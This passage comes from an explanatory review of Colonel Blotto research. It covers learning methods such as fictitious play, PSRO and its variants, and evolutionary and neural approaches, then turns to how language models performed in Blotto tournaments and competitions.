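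Anthony and colleagues found the same problem with ten troops on three battlefields. When each new strategy was an exact best response to the previous one, every strategy was fully exploitable. Choosing at random among the allocations that tied as best responses made the strategies less exploitable, but they still didn't get steadily closer to equilibrium.

The five-troop game shows why. Suppose a player starts by choosing each of the 21 allocations equally often, then repeatedly switches to an equal mixture of all the best responses.

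| Step | Strategy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All 21 allocations | 0.29 |
| 1 | The three orderings of (2,2,1) | 0.33 |
| 2 | The six orderings of (3,2,0) | 0 |
| 3 | All 15 orderings of (3,2,0), (3,1,1) and (4,1,0) | 0.20 |
| 4 | The three orderings of (2,2,1) | 0.33 |

The player reaches an equilibrium at step 2 but immediately leaves it, because 15 allocations tie as best responses to the shuffled (3,2,0) and mixing them equally is not an equilibrium strategy. The cycle repeats from step 4.

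### Keeping earlier strategies

Fictitious play, the learning rule in the simulation of Arad and Rubinstein's game, avoids this by responding to the opponent's whole history instead of only the latest strategy. After t rounds, each past choice has a weight of 1/t, so each new response changes the average less. Anthony and colleagues found that fictitious play got steadily closer to equilibrium in the ten-troop game in which exact best responses to the latest strategy made no progress.

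Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, also keep earlier strategies but choose their weights differently:

1. Start with a small population of strategies.
2. Play the members against each other and record the results in a payoff table.
3. Find an equilibrium of that table, which gives a mixture of the members.
4. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against this mixture.
5. Add the new agent to the population and return to step 2. Stop when training no longer finds an agent that beats the mixture.

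PSRO generalises Double Oracle, which adds exact best responses. The routine that produces the response is called the "oracle", and in PSRO it can be a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from rewards and needs no formula for the best response.

In the five-troop game, PSRO can start with (3,2,0) and add (0,3,2), then (2,0,3). The equilibrium of the resulting payoff table plays each with probability 1/3, and no allocation beats that mixture on average. PSRO therefore stops after finding only three of the 21 allocations.

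PSRO does not always make steady progress. If it starts with the population (2,2,1), (3,0,2) and (0,1,4), the equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 1/3. One best response is (3,2,0), which beats (0,1,4) and draws with the other two. Once PSRO adds it, nothing in the population beats (3,2,0), so the new equilibrium puts at least half the weight on it. The exploitability then rises to at least 1/2, although the old, safer mixture is still available.

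### Rectified Nash response

Balduzzi and colleagues compared four ways of choosing training opponents. They used majority scoring with ten troops on three battlefields, which gives 66 allocations.

| Method | Training opponents |
|---|---|
| Self-play | The latest agent |
| Uniform response | All earlier agents, equally weighted |
| Nash response | An equilibrium mixture of earlier agents |
| Rectified Nash response | For each agent in the equilibrium mixture, only the members it beats or draws with |

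Uniform response is closely related to fictitious play, and Nash response is the PSRO method described above. Rectified Nash response, the new method, builds on agents' strengths and ignores their weaknesses.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that fixing agents' weaknesses can make them more alike. If rock trains against paper, it becomes more like scissors, and if all three train against the strategy that beats them, they drift towards one another. Training each against the strategy it already beats pushes them further apart. Under ordinary Nash response, there is also no reason to continue training once the population can form an equilibrium strategy, even if it lacks agents that would exploit weak opponents more effectively.

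In the Blotto experiment, each agent produced three numbers, which the program converted into shares and rounded to whole troops adding up to ten. Small changes in those numbers often left the allocation unchanged, so the payoff didn't show which way to adjust them. The researchers therefore used a reinforcement-learning method called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation as the oracle.

The comparison covered 1,000 games, with the same number of oracle calls for each method. The measure was relative population performance, which is the value of the game between two populations when each mixes its members optimally. Rectified Nash response outperformed all three alternatives over a wide range of training budgets. Uniform response and Nash response performed about equally well, and self-play came last.

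That comparison put self-play at a disadvantage because self-play produces one final agent, while the other methods produce a population. If that agent uses a fixed allocation, a population needs only one member that beats it to win every game. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents that self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed both uniform response and Nash response in Blotto.

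The loop of (3,2,0), (0,3,2) and (2,0,3) suggests an explanation for this result, which they describe as surprising. Self-play cycles through allocations that each beat the previous one, and these can make a good mixture if they are kept. Much of self-play's poor result may therefore come from discarding its earlier agents.

The same change helped less in Differentiable Lotto, a game that Balduzzi and colleagues designed so that agents could learn from gradients. Gradients measure how small adjustments to a strategy affect its payoff. In the game, nine customers are at random points in a square. Each agent places several servers and divides one unit of mass among them. Every customer splits one unit of demand among both agents' servers, with larger shares for nearer ones. An agent's payoff is the sum of demand times mass across its servers, minus the same sum for its opponent. Each agent's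 servers must keep a fixed average distance from their centre, so the agent can't put them all in one place.

Over 500 games, rectified Nash response again performed best. Self-play still came last, though by a smaller margin, when the researchers kept all its agents. The researchers also tracked the range of payoff patterns that each population could produce by mixing its members. Only rectified Nash response widened this range at every step.

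These results show that the rectified populations had better answers to the rival populations, but they don't show how hard the rectified populations' mixtures were to exploit. Exploitability is easy to calculate exactly in a game with 66 allocations and would be a more direct test.

### Doubts about rectified training

Ignoring weaknesses can make an agent miss a better strategy. Perez Nieves and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the others by 2/5 of a point. Starting from rock, rectified Nash response adds paper and then scissors, but never adds the fourth strategy.

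At that point, the agent playing rock trains only against rock and scissors. Rock averages 1/2 against those two and the fourth strategy earns only 2/5, so the agent keeps playing rock. The agents playing paper and scissors keep their strategies for the same reason, and training produces nothing new. Ordinary Nash response trains against all three strategies together. Rock, paper and scissors each average zero against them, while the fourth strategy earns 2/5, so ordinary Nash response finds the fourth strategy immediately.

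*Pipeline PSRO* (2020) found a similar weakness in Leduc poker, a small poker game with six cards. Rectified PSRO never reached low exploitability in three runs with different random seeds. The paper's own method, which trains several agents in parallel, reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler parallel version of PSRO. A method that looks good on relative population performance can therefore do badly on exploitability, though this doesn't show how rectified training would do in Blotto.

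### Later versions of PSRO

Perez Nieves and colleagues tested a different way to encourage variety on the same ten-troop Blotto game. Their method, diverse PSRO, trains each new agent to maximise

payoff against the opponent's mixture + τ × diversity of the enlarged population,

where τ sets the importance of diversity. To measure diversity, they compare the agents' rows in the payoff table M:

diversity = trace of I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹,

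where I is the identity matrix. Agents with similar results against the same opponents add little. For example, rock, paper and scissors have a diversity of 1.5. A second copy of scissors raises this to 1.67, and no number of copies can raise it above 2.

In ten games of Blotto, diverse PSRO had consistently lower exploitability than ordinary and rectified PSRO. Low exploitability is stronger evidence of safe play than relative population performance. The result doesn't show that diversity always helps, since Yao and colleagues found cases in which this kind of diversity measure rewards the wrong strategies.

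Other versions deal with PSRO's uneven progress. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) describes anytime PSRO, which looks for the mixture of existing strategies that is hardest to exploit in the full game. In the example where adding (3,2,0) raised the exploitability to at least 1/2, this method could keep the old mixture, whose exploitability was 1/3.

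*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) adds randomised strategies to the population. Anytime PSRO adds only fixed best responses, so it may need a large population, and a randomised strategy can sometimes reduce exploitability more than a fixed one. In the five-troop game, one agent that plays (3,2,0) in random order would be enough to reach equilibrium, whereas a method that adds fixed allocations has to add them one at a time.

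### Sampled best responses with several players

Even one exact best response can be expensive to compute, especially with several opponents. Anthony and colleagues' cheaper substitute, the sampled best response, works as follows:

1. Draw B sets of opponents' choices from the opponents' current strategies.
2. Draw C candidate allocations for the player.
3. Test every candidate against all B sets, and keep the one with the highest average payoff.

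They first combined this with fictitious play, using 10 sets of opponents' choices and 50 candidates. They measured progress by NashConv, the sum of all players' possible gains from switching strategies. In four two-player games of increasing size, the sampled version was 1,203 to 2,834 times faster than exact fictitious play at reaching a NashConv of about 0.2. This speedup grew with the size of the game. But sampling errors eventually stopped the sampled version from improving, and exact fictitious play overtook it.

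The researchers also tested games of three players with ten troops each, four with eight, and five with six, all on three battlefields. The players who won the most battlefields shared a reward of 1, and the others shared a loss of 1.

With more than two players, fictitious play needn't approach a Nash equilibrium, so the experiments measured the distance to a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. This distance is the sum of the average gains that players could have made by using one fixed allocation throughout, with negative gains counted as zero. In the two largest games, sampling 64 sets of opponents' choices and 64 candidate allocations brought the distance to 0.3 or less. Exact fictitious play was still more than three times as far away after six hours.

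The method's performance depended on the number of samples. With very few sets of opponents' choices to test candidates against, it worked best with only two to four candidates. More candidates helped once there were more sets. Anthony and colleagues suggest that this is because picking the highest of several rough estimates tends to favour a candidate whose estimate is high by chance.

They then modelled how the method would work with a neural network trained to imitate sampled best responses. In each round, they drew 1,000 best responses and used the frequencies of the chosen allocations as the next strategy. This assumes that the network imitates the sample perfectly, so the experiment leaves out training errors.

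The researchers varied which strategies supplied the opponents' choices and the candidates.

| Source of opponents' choices | Best source of candidates | Distance to equilibrium after a long run |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen earlier round | A randomly chosen earlier round | Generally lower |
| The latest round | No clear winner, but mixing the initial and latest strategies was a safe choice | Generally higher, though that safe choice did as well in two of the three games |

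With sampled responses, even training against only the latest strategy worked fairly well, although it had failed completely with exact best responses. Each sampled response is computed against a different small set of opponents' choices, so the responses vary and together form a mixed strategy.

These experiments are good evidence about the training rules, because the games were small enough to measure the distances exactly. They are weaker evidence about how safe an individual player's strategy is in the games with several players. A coarse correlated equilibrium describes the players' joint behaviour, and a strategy that did well as part of it may do badly if the other players change their strategies.

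Researchers may want an agent to play like people as well as be hard to exploit. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a learning rule that penalises an agent for moving away from a reference strategy. It illustrates the rule with the ten-troop Blotto game, using random play as the reference. A stronger penalty kept the agent closer to random play and made it easier to exploit.

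### Evolving allocations

*A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Vié, 2021) uses a method modelled on biological evolution. Each player starts with a set of random allocations, and the program scores each one against all of the opponent's. To create a new allocation, it selects three, favouring those with higher scores, and averages the best two with random weights. It sometimes replaces the result with a random allocation or moves a small amount between two battlefields. The program always keeps the best allocation unchanged.

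In Vié's model, the payoff is the total value of the battlefields won, and each player has their own values for the battlefields. The game has a simple equilibrium when budgets are equal, the number of battlefields is very large, and each player's values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose both players send σ(v) troops to a battlefield they value at v, where σ(v) increases with v. A player who sends σ(v) troops then wins with probability v, the chance that the opponent values the battlefield less. An extra troop raises this probability by 1/σ′(v), which is worth v/σ′(v). In equilibrium, an extra troop must be worth the same on every battlefield, so σ′(v) is proportional to v and σ(v) is proportional to v².

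A battlefield worth twice as much as another gets four times as many troops, and the more valuable half of the battlefields get 7/8 of the total. The player doesn't need to randomise, because the opponent can't predict the allocation without knowing the player's values. An opponent who learned them could give up the player's most valuable battlefields and send more troops than the player to almost all the others.

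Vié reports that the algorithm converges to the known equilibrium when budgets are equal. When they are unequal, the weaker player learns to concentrate its troops on the battlefields it values most. This resembles the guerrilla strategy in Roberson's solution and the behaviour of weaker players in experiments.

The match with a known solution supports the method for equal budgets. Vié had no such solution for unequal budgets and different battlefield values, so those results show only which allocations did well against opponents that evolved alongside them. A best-response check would help, and it would take little computation because the payoff is a sum over battlefields.

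The way the algorithm combines allocations is another reason to check, because averaging allocations is different from choosing among them at random. In the five-troop game, choosing among (3,2,0), (0,3,2) and (2,0,3) with equal probability is safe, but their average is an even split of 1⅔ troops per battlefield, which always loses to (3,2,0). Averaging a family of allocations may therefore remove useful variety.

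### Q-learning against random opponents

In *Reinforcement Learning Agents in Colonel Blotto*, Noel (2022) trained an agent for a million games with ten troops, three battlefields and majority scoring. The opponent chose each of the 66 allocations with equal probability. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates how much each action earns (its Q-value). It chose the allocation with the highest Q-value 80% of the time and explored at random otherwise.

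After about 200 games, the agent began to win clearly more often than its opponent. Its four highest Q-values were for (4,0,6), (5,0,5), (0,4,6) and (6,1,3). Noel concludes that the best strategy against a random opponent is to sacrifice one battlefield and split the troops almost evenly between the other two.

The game is small enough to check this conclusion exactly. The table gives results against all 66 allocations under Noel's rules. It doesn't matter which battlefield gets which number of troops, because the opponent treats every battlefield alike.

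| Allocation | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,3,3) | 33 | 21 | 12 | +0.32 |
| (6,3,1) | 27 | 21 | 18 | +0.14 |
| (5,5,0) | 25 | 21 | 20 | +0.08 |
| (6,4,0) | 24 | 21 | 21 | +0.05 |

The best response is (4,3,3), the most even split possible. Of the allocations that the agent ranked highest, (6,3,1) does moderately well and the others do only slightly better than break even.

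Random error in the Q-values is a likely reason. Noel used a constant learning rate of 0.1, so each new result counts for a tenth of the updated estimate. The Q-value of (4,3,3) would typically be wrong by about 0.17 even after a million games. That error is large enough to change the ranking, since (4,3,3) and (5,5,0) differ by only 0.24 on average.

Noel's results with ten random opponents also suggest random error. The agent ranked (5,0,5) among the four best allocations and (0,5,5) among the four worst, although the two are equally good against opponents who choose uniformly at random. The general shift toward concentrating troops does make sense, because a player must send more troops to a battlefield than any of the ten opponents to win it.

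Noel's experiment shows that the agent learned to beat random opponents, but not that it found the best strategy against them or became hard to exploit. An agent that always plays the allocation with the highest Q-value loses every game to an opponent who knows that allocation.

### Neural networks and divisible troops

A neural network usually gives the same output for the same input, which is a serious weakness in Blotto. One solution is to give the network random numbers as input and train it to turn them into allocations. The network then represents a mixed strategy, and each new set of random numbers produces a new draw from it.

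*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) trained networks on a smoothed version of Blotto, in which sending slightly more troops to a battlefield wins slightly more than half its value. The networks learned to avoid even splits and allocations that put all troops on one battlefield. An opponent can exploit either by concentrating troops on two battlefields.

The amount of randomness in the input also matters. In *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, Martin and Sandholm (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each on a game with three battlefields and equal budgets. To improve a network, they changed its parameters slightly in opposite directions, compared the payoffs, and moved the parameters towards the better one. They ran each experiment with 20 random seeds.

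Networks without random input always chose the same allocation, which is bound to do badly. Adding one random number as input helped only slightly, but networks with two or more played well. With three battlefields, choosing the troops for two of them determines the third, so the possible allocations form a two-dimensional triangle. A network with one random input can normally produce only the allocations along a curve in that triangle. A curve can be enough in theory, since Weinstein's optimal strategy uses only allocations along a one-dimensional path, but the networks didn't learn such a strategy.

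With two random inputs, the learned strategies converged to Gross and Wagner's hemisphere solution. Martin and Sandholm also estimated NashConv by testing 231 possible replies, which are all the ways to divide 20 equal units among three battlefields. Bichler and Ghosh showed for unequal budgets that the best reply may lie between such grid points. A low estimate could therefore miss a weakness, but the match with a known optimal strategy makes the result much more convincing.

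In another experiment, Martin and Sandholm drew each player's budget at random before every game and told both players both budgets. Each network therefore had to learn a strategy for every pair of budgets, not just one. They contrast this with earlier methods for divisible troops, which don't learn strategies that carry over to new budgets. Those methods include the version of fictitious play in *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Games* (2020).

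Martin and Sandholm's 2024 method goes back to keeping a list of allocations, but with a fixed length. PSRO keeps adding strategies, so its payoff table grows, while this method adjusts the existing allocations and their probabilities at the same time. Longer lists gave lower exploitability, and a list with only one allocation failed, as expected.

They measured this on a smoothed game, in which a player who sends a and b troops' worth of budget against each other wins a share of

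1 / (1 + e^(−20(a − b)))

of the battlefield, where a is the player's share of its budget sent there and b is the opponent's. With 100 troops each, a lead of one troop wins only 55% of the battlefield's value, and a lead of five wins 73%. In the original game, either lead wins all of it. An opponent who knows a short list of allocations can take advantage of such small leads, so a strategy with low exploitability in the smoothed game may be much easier to exploit under the original rules.

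## How language models play

Most language models play Blotto without any training on the game. They read a description of the rules and write down an allocation, much as Arad and Rubinstein's students did. A model may score well because it predicted how its opponents would play, or because it used a pattern that happened to work against them. In some contests, it may simply have made fewer illegal moves.

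### People against models in a nine-state election

In autumn 2025, Dagaev and colleagues ran round-robin tournaments for people and language models. Each entry divided up to 100 trips among nine states. Each state had one vote, which tied entries split equally, and the entry with a majority of votes won the match. Only people took part in the first tournament. The second added one entry from each of 23 models, and the third had as many entries from models as from people. People took all the top ten places in both tournaments that included models.

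| Tournament | Entries from people | Entries from models | Winning allocation | Winner's match points | Tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 0 | (4,13,3,17,21,3,21,5,13) | 166 of 204 | 147 |
| 2 | 207 | 23 | (4,13,3,17,21,3,21,5,13) | 187 of 229 | 165.5 |
| 3 | 207 | 207 | (2,22,3,14,22,17,15,4,1) | 357 of 413 | 340 |

The second tournament is weaker evidence than it looks. Models made up only a tenth of the field, so people would have filled the top ten about a third of the time even if models played equally well. In the third tournament, the same chance was only about 1 in 1,100.

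The leading plans were very similar. Of the 30 entries in the three top-ten lists, 29 sent more than 11 trips to each of exactly five states, the fewest needed for a majority, and 28 sent at least one trip to every state.

The winner of the third tournament shows why this worked. Against an opponent who sends 11 trips to every state, it wins the five states where it sends more than 11. Against (20,20,20,20,20,0,0,0,0), it wins only two of the contested states, but it also takes the four that the opponent left empty. It sent only five trips in total to two of those four.

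Like every other entry, though, this one was easy to exploit. An opponent who knew the entry could win with just 29 trips by sending one more trip than it did to each of its five weakest states.

### How the models divided their trips

The models stayed much closer to an even split. The table sorts the entries in the third tournament by number of strong states, meaning those with more than 11 trips.

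| Strong states | Entries from people | Entries from models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 57 |
| 1 | 14 | 56 |
| 2 to 4 | 55 | 27 |
| 5 | 100 | 39 |
| 6 to 8 | 34 | 28 |

Dagaev and colleagues publish percentages for entries with one to eight strong states. The first row, for entries with none, is 100% minus the sum of those percentages. No entry could have nine or more, because nine strong states would take at least 108 trips, which is more than an entry is allowed.

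An entry with no strong state uses at most 99 trips, so more than a quarter of the models' entries wasted at least one trip. The obvious example is a plan that sends 11 trips to every state. It loses by five votes to four against the same plan with the hundredth trip added anywhere, and it also loses to any plan with at least 12 trips in each of five states.

In the third tournament, 43% of the models' numbers ended in 1, compared with 18.5% of the people's. About 85% of the models' numbers ended in 0, 1 or 2. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that many models chose 11 because it is close to one ninth of 100. People also favored some numbers, and several of the leading plans used 21, which beats an opponent who divides all 100 trips equally among five states.

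The group with one strong state is harder to interpret because it includes two different plans. One is to send 12 trips to one state and 11 to each of the others, and the other is to send nearly all of them to a single state. Dagaev and colleagues treat both as the lowest level of reasoning. In this group, the models' entries won an average of 4.14 states per match and the people's entries won 3.29, perhaps because more of the people had sent nearly all their trips to one state.

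### Which models did well

In the third tournament, people won an average of 4.63 states per match and models won 4.37. The gap looks small partly because about half of each entry's matches were person against person or model against model, where the average is always 4.5. In matches between a person and a model, the averages work out to about 4.76 for people and 4.24 for models.

The difference in matches won was larger. Entries from the 26 models averaged about 175 match points in the published results, which implies an average of about 238 for people. In matches between people and models, people took about 65% of the points.

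| Entrant | Entries | Average match points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 9 | 294 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 | 291 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 10 | 277 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 8 | 268 |
| All people | 207 | 238 |
| Qwen3 Max (Alibaba) | 8 | 238 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 9 | 210 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 12 | 178 |
| All models | 207 | 175 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 8 | 129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 5 | 67 |

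People produced the best individual entries and had a higher overall average than the models, although four models clearly beat the average person's score and a fifth matched it. The models' average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, because the top four averaged 282 points and the other 22 averaged 153. People also had more chances to produce an outstanding entry, with 207 entries compared with 36 from the top four models.

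The people were not a typical sample either. The researchers recruited volunteers through YouTube and their own social networks, and just over half of those who entered had a background in science, technology or mathematics.

Larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), averaged 169 points, while Qwen3 32B averaged 79.

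Dagaev and colleagues also ran a regression on the people's entries to see which kinds of plan did well. Plans with five strong states earned 34 to 44 more points than those with one, depending on the tournament. These are almost certainly not match points, because people averaged 238 match points in the third tournament, while the regression's baseline there is only about 5.

The figures fit the prize scale, which gave 200 points for first place, one point for 100th and none below that. On that scale, a player who finished 57th got 44 points more than one who finished outside the top 100. The regression therefore mostly describes who reached the upper part of the ranking, and it doesn't show how many more matches they won.

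### What the models could do before answering

The models worked under tighter conditions than the people. Their prompt contained the rules and scoring, the expected number of entries (several hundred from people and a similar number from models), and an instruction to score as many points as possible. They had to reply with a single JSON object, a standard format for structured data, containing the nine numbers, their total and an explanation.

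The models had to answer a single prompt, which didn't mention code or any other tool. People had time to prepare, since the organisers extended the deadline by almost two weeks, and the entry form didn't forbid simulating the tournament on a computer. A model that could write and run a simulation might have done better.

The reply format also placed the explanation after the numbers, so a model that doesn't reason before replying had to choose an allocation before it could work anything out in writing. This may be one reason Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons first, averaged 210 points while the ordinary version averaged only 129. However, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, which also reasons first, averaged only 111.

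Some models gave illegal answers, for example by using more than 100 trips. The organisers replaced these with new entries from randomly chosen models, so illegal answers didn't directly lower a model's average. Models that gave more illegal answers also tended to score lower.

### Nine rounds against the same opponent

*MINDGAMES* describes a competition, held for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, that let agents learn about an opponent over several rounds. It attracted 944 agents from 76 teams and included Blotto and three other games. In each of Blotto's nine rounds, two agents each divided up to 20 troops among three battlefields, and their allocations stayed hidden until the round ended. The agent that won more rounds won the game.

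The final stage had 1,491 Blotto games and two divisions, one for models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and weights anyone can download, and one with no size limit. The ratings come from TrueSkill, so they depend on the opponents in each division.

| Division | Team and method | Rating | Games | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | In2AI: 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 98 | 87% |
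| Small models | STARS: 8-billion-parameter model that writes and runs code | 31.8 | 105 | 62% |
| Small models | RLGaming: 8-billion-parameter model trained on recorded games | 29.8 | 243 | 48% |
| No limit | RLGaming: GPT-5 with a special prompt for each game | 46.0 | 162 | 78% |
| No limit | In2AI: best-rated version of its trained model | 44.5 | 31 | 97% |

In the division with no size limit, In2AI's small trained model had the highest combined rating across Blotto, the word game Codenames and a three-player prisoner's dilemma. It scored 38.0, compared with 37.1 for RLGaming's prompted GPT-5. GPT-5 had the higher rating in Blotto alone, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty of 2.2 points in In2AI's rating, which is based on only 31 games.

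In2AI trained Qwen3 8B, one of the models in the election tournament, in two phases. At first, it played against a mid-sized open model prompted to play aggressively, cooperatively, unpredictably or analytically. Later opponents included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In Blotto, the reward depended on both the result of the game and the share of rounds won, and illegal moves were penalized.

This training probably taught the model how other language models tend to play. That is useful in a contest against language models, but it doesn't show that the model can work out an unfamiliar opponent's habits during a game.

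STARS left its model's parameters unchanged and instead had the model write short programs to calculate legal allocations. This improved its Blotto results by 22% relative to versions without code. Arithmetic errors may therefore explain some of the apparent weakness in language models' strategies.

### Winning because the opponent broke the rules

An agent that made two illegal moves in a row lost the game immediately. This rule ended about 127 Blotto games in the final stage, or 8.5%, compared with 16.5% in an earlier open stage. About nine in ten of the final-stage failures came from answers the program couldn't read, and the rest came from impossible allocations.

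One agent caused 77 of the failures and lost 77 of its 79 games because of them. The organisers describe the Blotto ranking as relatively easy to interpret. That is fair for the top three small-model agents, because illegal moves decided very few of their games.

Win rates are a less reliable measure of skill for lower-ranked agents. The fourth-placed agent in the small-model division won about 73 of its 183 games, but 71 of those wins came from opponents' forfeits. It won only about two of the 112 games that ended normally. Its overall win rate of 40% is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well it divided its troops.

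### A much smaller network

One team used language models only to train its player, a neural network with 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the small language models in the contest. Two language models suggested moves, and the team tested each suggestion with four simulated continuations. The team used the resulting comparisons between better and worse moves, about 2,300 in total, to train a teacher model, and then trained the small network to imitate it.

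| Training | Games won | Games with more than 60% of troops on one battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 58.4% | 14.2% |
| With imitation of the teacher | 67.9% | 8.8% |
| Full training programme | 78.4% | Not reported |

The 78.4% figure comes from 1,000 games of Blotto, but the team's account in *MINDGAMES* doesn't name the opponents. It separately reports a 55.6% win rate against language models, without saying in which game. The 78.4% therefore can't be compared with GPT-5's 78% in the competition. The published margin of error, about one percentage point, also looks too small, since 1,000 independent games would give a margin of about 2.6 points.

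The improvement from one row to the next is better evidence, provided the opponents stayed the same. It suggests that advice from language models helped the network avoid very lopsided allocations. It also shows that a network can play Blotto without any general ability to reason in words.

### One model, eight languages

A model's Blotto results can change a lot with the language of its instructions. *Skill Issue*, published in August 2026, tested this by having two copies of the same model play each other, each reading the rules in a different language. It used the competition's version of Blotto but required players to place all 20 troops. The study covered eight languages, six games and three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model played 28,800 games of Blotto.

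For each pair of languages, the researchers subtracted the share of games lost from the share won. They averaged each language's margins over its seven rivals, then measured the gap between the best and worst languages. If the best language won every game and the worst lost every game, the gap would be 2.

| Model | Blotto | Nim | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
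| Qwen3 4B | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 1.28 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Average | 1.07 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Of the six games, Blotto had the largest average gap between a model's best and worst languages. The gap for Qwen3 4B was 1.48, which could mean that it wins 87% of its games in its best language and 13% in its worst. The model's parameters and the rules are the same in both languages, so a model's score depends greatly on how the game is presented.

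The cause of the gap in Blotto is less clear, but illegal moves could explain part of it. A player who makes an illegal move gets one chance to correct it before losing the game. The study doesn't report how often players made illegal moves in Blotto. In Kuhn poker, where a move is a single word, Ministral's rate of illegal moves ranged from 8.8% in Chinese to 20.9% in Hebrew. A Blotto move is harder to write because it consists of three numbers that must add up to exactly 20.

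Small differences in habit could explain another part. The instructions give (7,7,6) as an example of the format, and a model might copy it. If the same model tended to play (8,8,4) in another language, it would beat the copied example and could win all nine rounds, even if it reasoned equally well in both languages.

In some of the other games, the researchers kept the language of the instructions but changed the language the model reasoned in. When Gemma read the rules of tic-tac-toe in German but reasoned in English, it closed 89% of the gap between its German and English results. In Kuhn poker, switching to a stronger language helped less. The same test on Blotto, along with a count of illegal moves, would help separate poor reasoning from poor rule-following. The researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

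### Newer models with almost equal scores

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, tested ten open-weight models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Several were newer than those in the election tournament. Each pair played 300 separate single-round games of Blotto, and the score was the number of battlefields won, on a scale from 0 to 100.

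All ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6. Granite 4.1 3B, one of the smallest, scored highest, while Llama 3.3 70B, the largest, scored 50.4. The same models scored from 8 to 49 in a game about two competing producers. Blotto therefore barely distinguished the models, although Ministral 3 3B was slightly but measurably behind the rest.

The scoring rule may hide larger differences. In the third election tournament, people won 51.4% of the states and models 48.6%, a gap of about three percentage points. The gap in match points was about 15 percentage points, because a candidate can win every match by five states to four and still take only 56% of the states. The models that Mammadli and colleagues tested might also be further apart under majority scoring.

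They also found that small tests are unreliable. Across their five games, the number of model pairs they could tell apart levelled off only after about 150 runs per pair. Most models had just eight to ten entries in the election tournament, which is a small sample by comparison, although each entry played 413 matches. Those matches reduce the uncertainty about how good an allocation was, but not about which allocation the model would give next time.

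These newer results cover only open-weight models of moderate size. The strongest models in the election tournament date from 2025, so neither study shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Prediction or pattern?

As with people, a single allocation doesn't show how a model chose it. A model that had memorised the winning allocation from the third tournament would beat both an even split and the plan with 20 trips in each of the first five states, without reasoning about either opponent.

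Dagaev and colleagues suggest that many models relied on templates that they hadn't adapted to their opponents. The large number of nearly even splits supports this explanation for the weaker models. The explanation is less convincing for the four models that outscored the average person, since the published results don't show which allocations they chose. Dagaev and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred levels of reasoning from the allocations and didn't observe the reasoning.

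The explanations the models had to give could offer some evidence, as the team messages did in Arad and Penczynski's experiment. But a model that wrote its numbers first may have invented its explanation afterwards.

Changing the opponents would be a stronger test. Suppose a researcher tells a model that every opponent will play (2,22,3,14,22,17,15,4,1). If the model answers with the same successful pattern, it draws every match. A model that uses the information can play (3,0,4,15,0,0,0,5,2), which wins five states and leaves 71 trips unused. The researcher could describe several such opponents and check whether the model's answer changes correctly each time, to distinguish a model that predicts its opponents' play from one that repeats a good template.

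The election tournaments came close to this design but didn't test it. Between the second and third tournaments, the only change to the prompt was the expected number of model entries, and it didn't indicate how those models would play. People were told about the same change and hardly adjusted their entries either.

Repeated rounds provide more evidence about whether an agent anticipates its opponent's allocations, but a win rate alone isn't enough to tell. The organisers of the NeurIPS competition conclude that some successful agents could do this, at least locally. An agent could also have won by randomising well, or by using patterns that had worked against similar models in training.

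The organisers also compared the text of the agents' answers and found that the three leading small-model agents gave very similar ones. They take this as a sign that winning strategies are alike. However, all Blotto answers follow the same format, and averaging their text can't show whether an agent's next allocation is predictable.

The competition's public records contain the moves from 9,319 Blotto games, so researchers could test directly whether agents predict their opponents' moves. They could score each of an agent's allocations against the current opponent's allocation in that round, then against allocations that other opponents used in the same round. If the agent is learning about its opponent, the first score should be higher, and the difference should grow over the nine rounds.

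None of these studies measured how exploitable the agents are, but the same records could show it. There are only 231 ways to place all 20 troops on three battlefields, so a computer can quickly find the best reply to an agent's usual mix of placements. Testing that reply on games left out of the calculation would show whether a highly rated agent is still hard to beat once an opponent knows how it usually plays.
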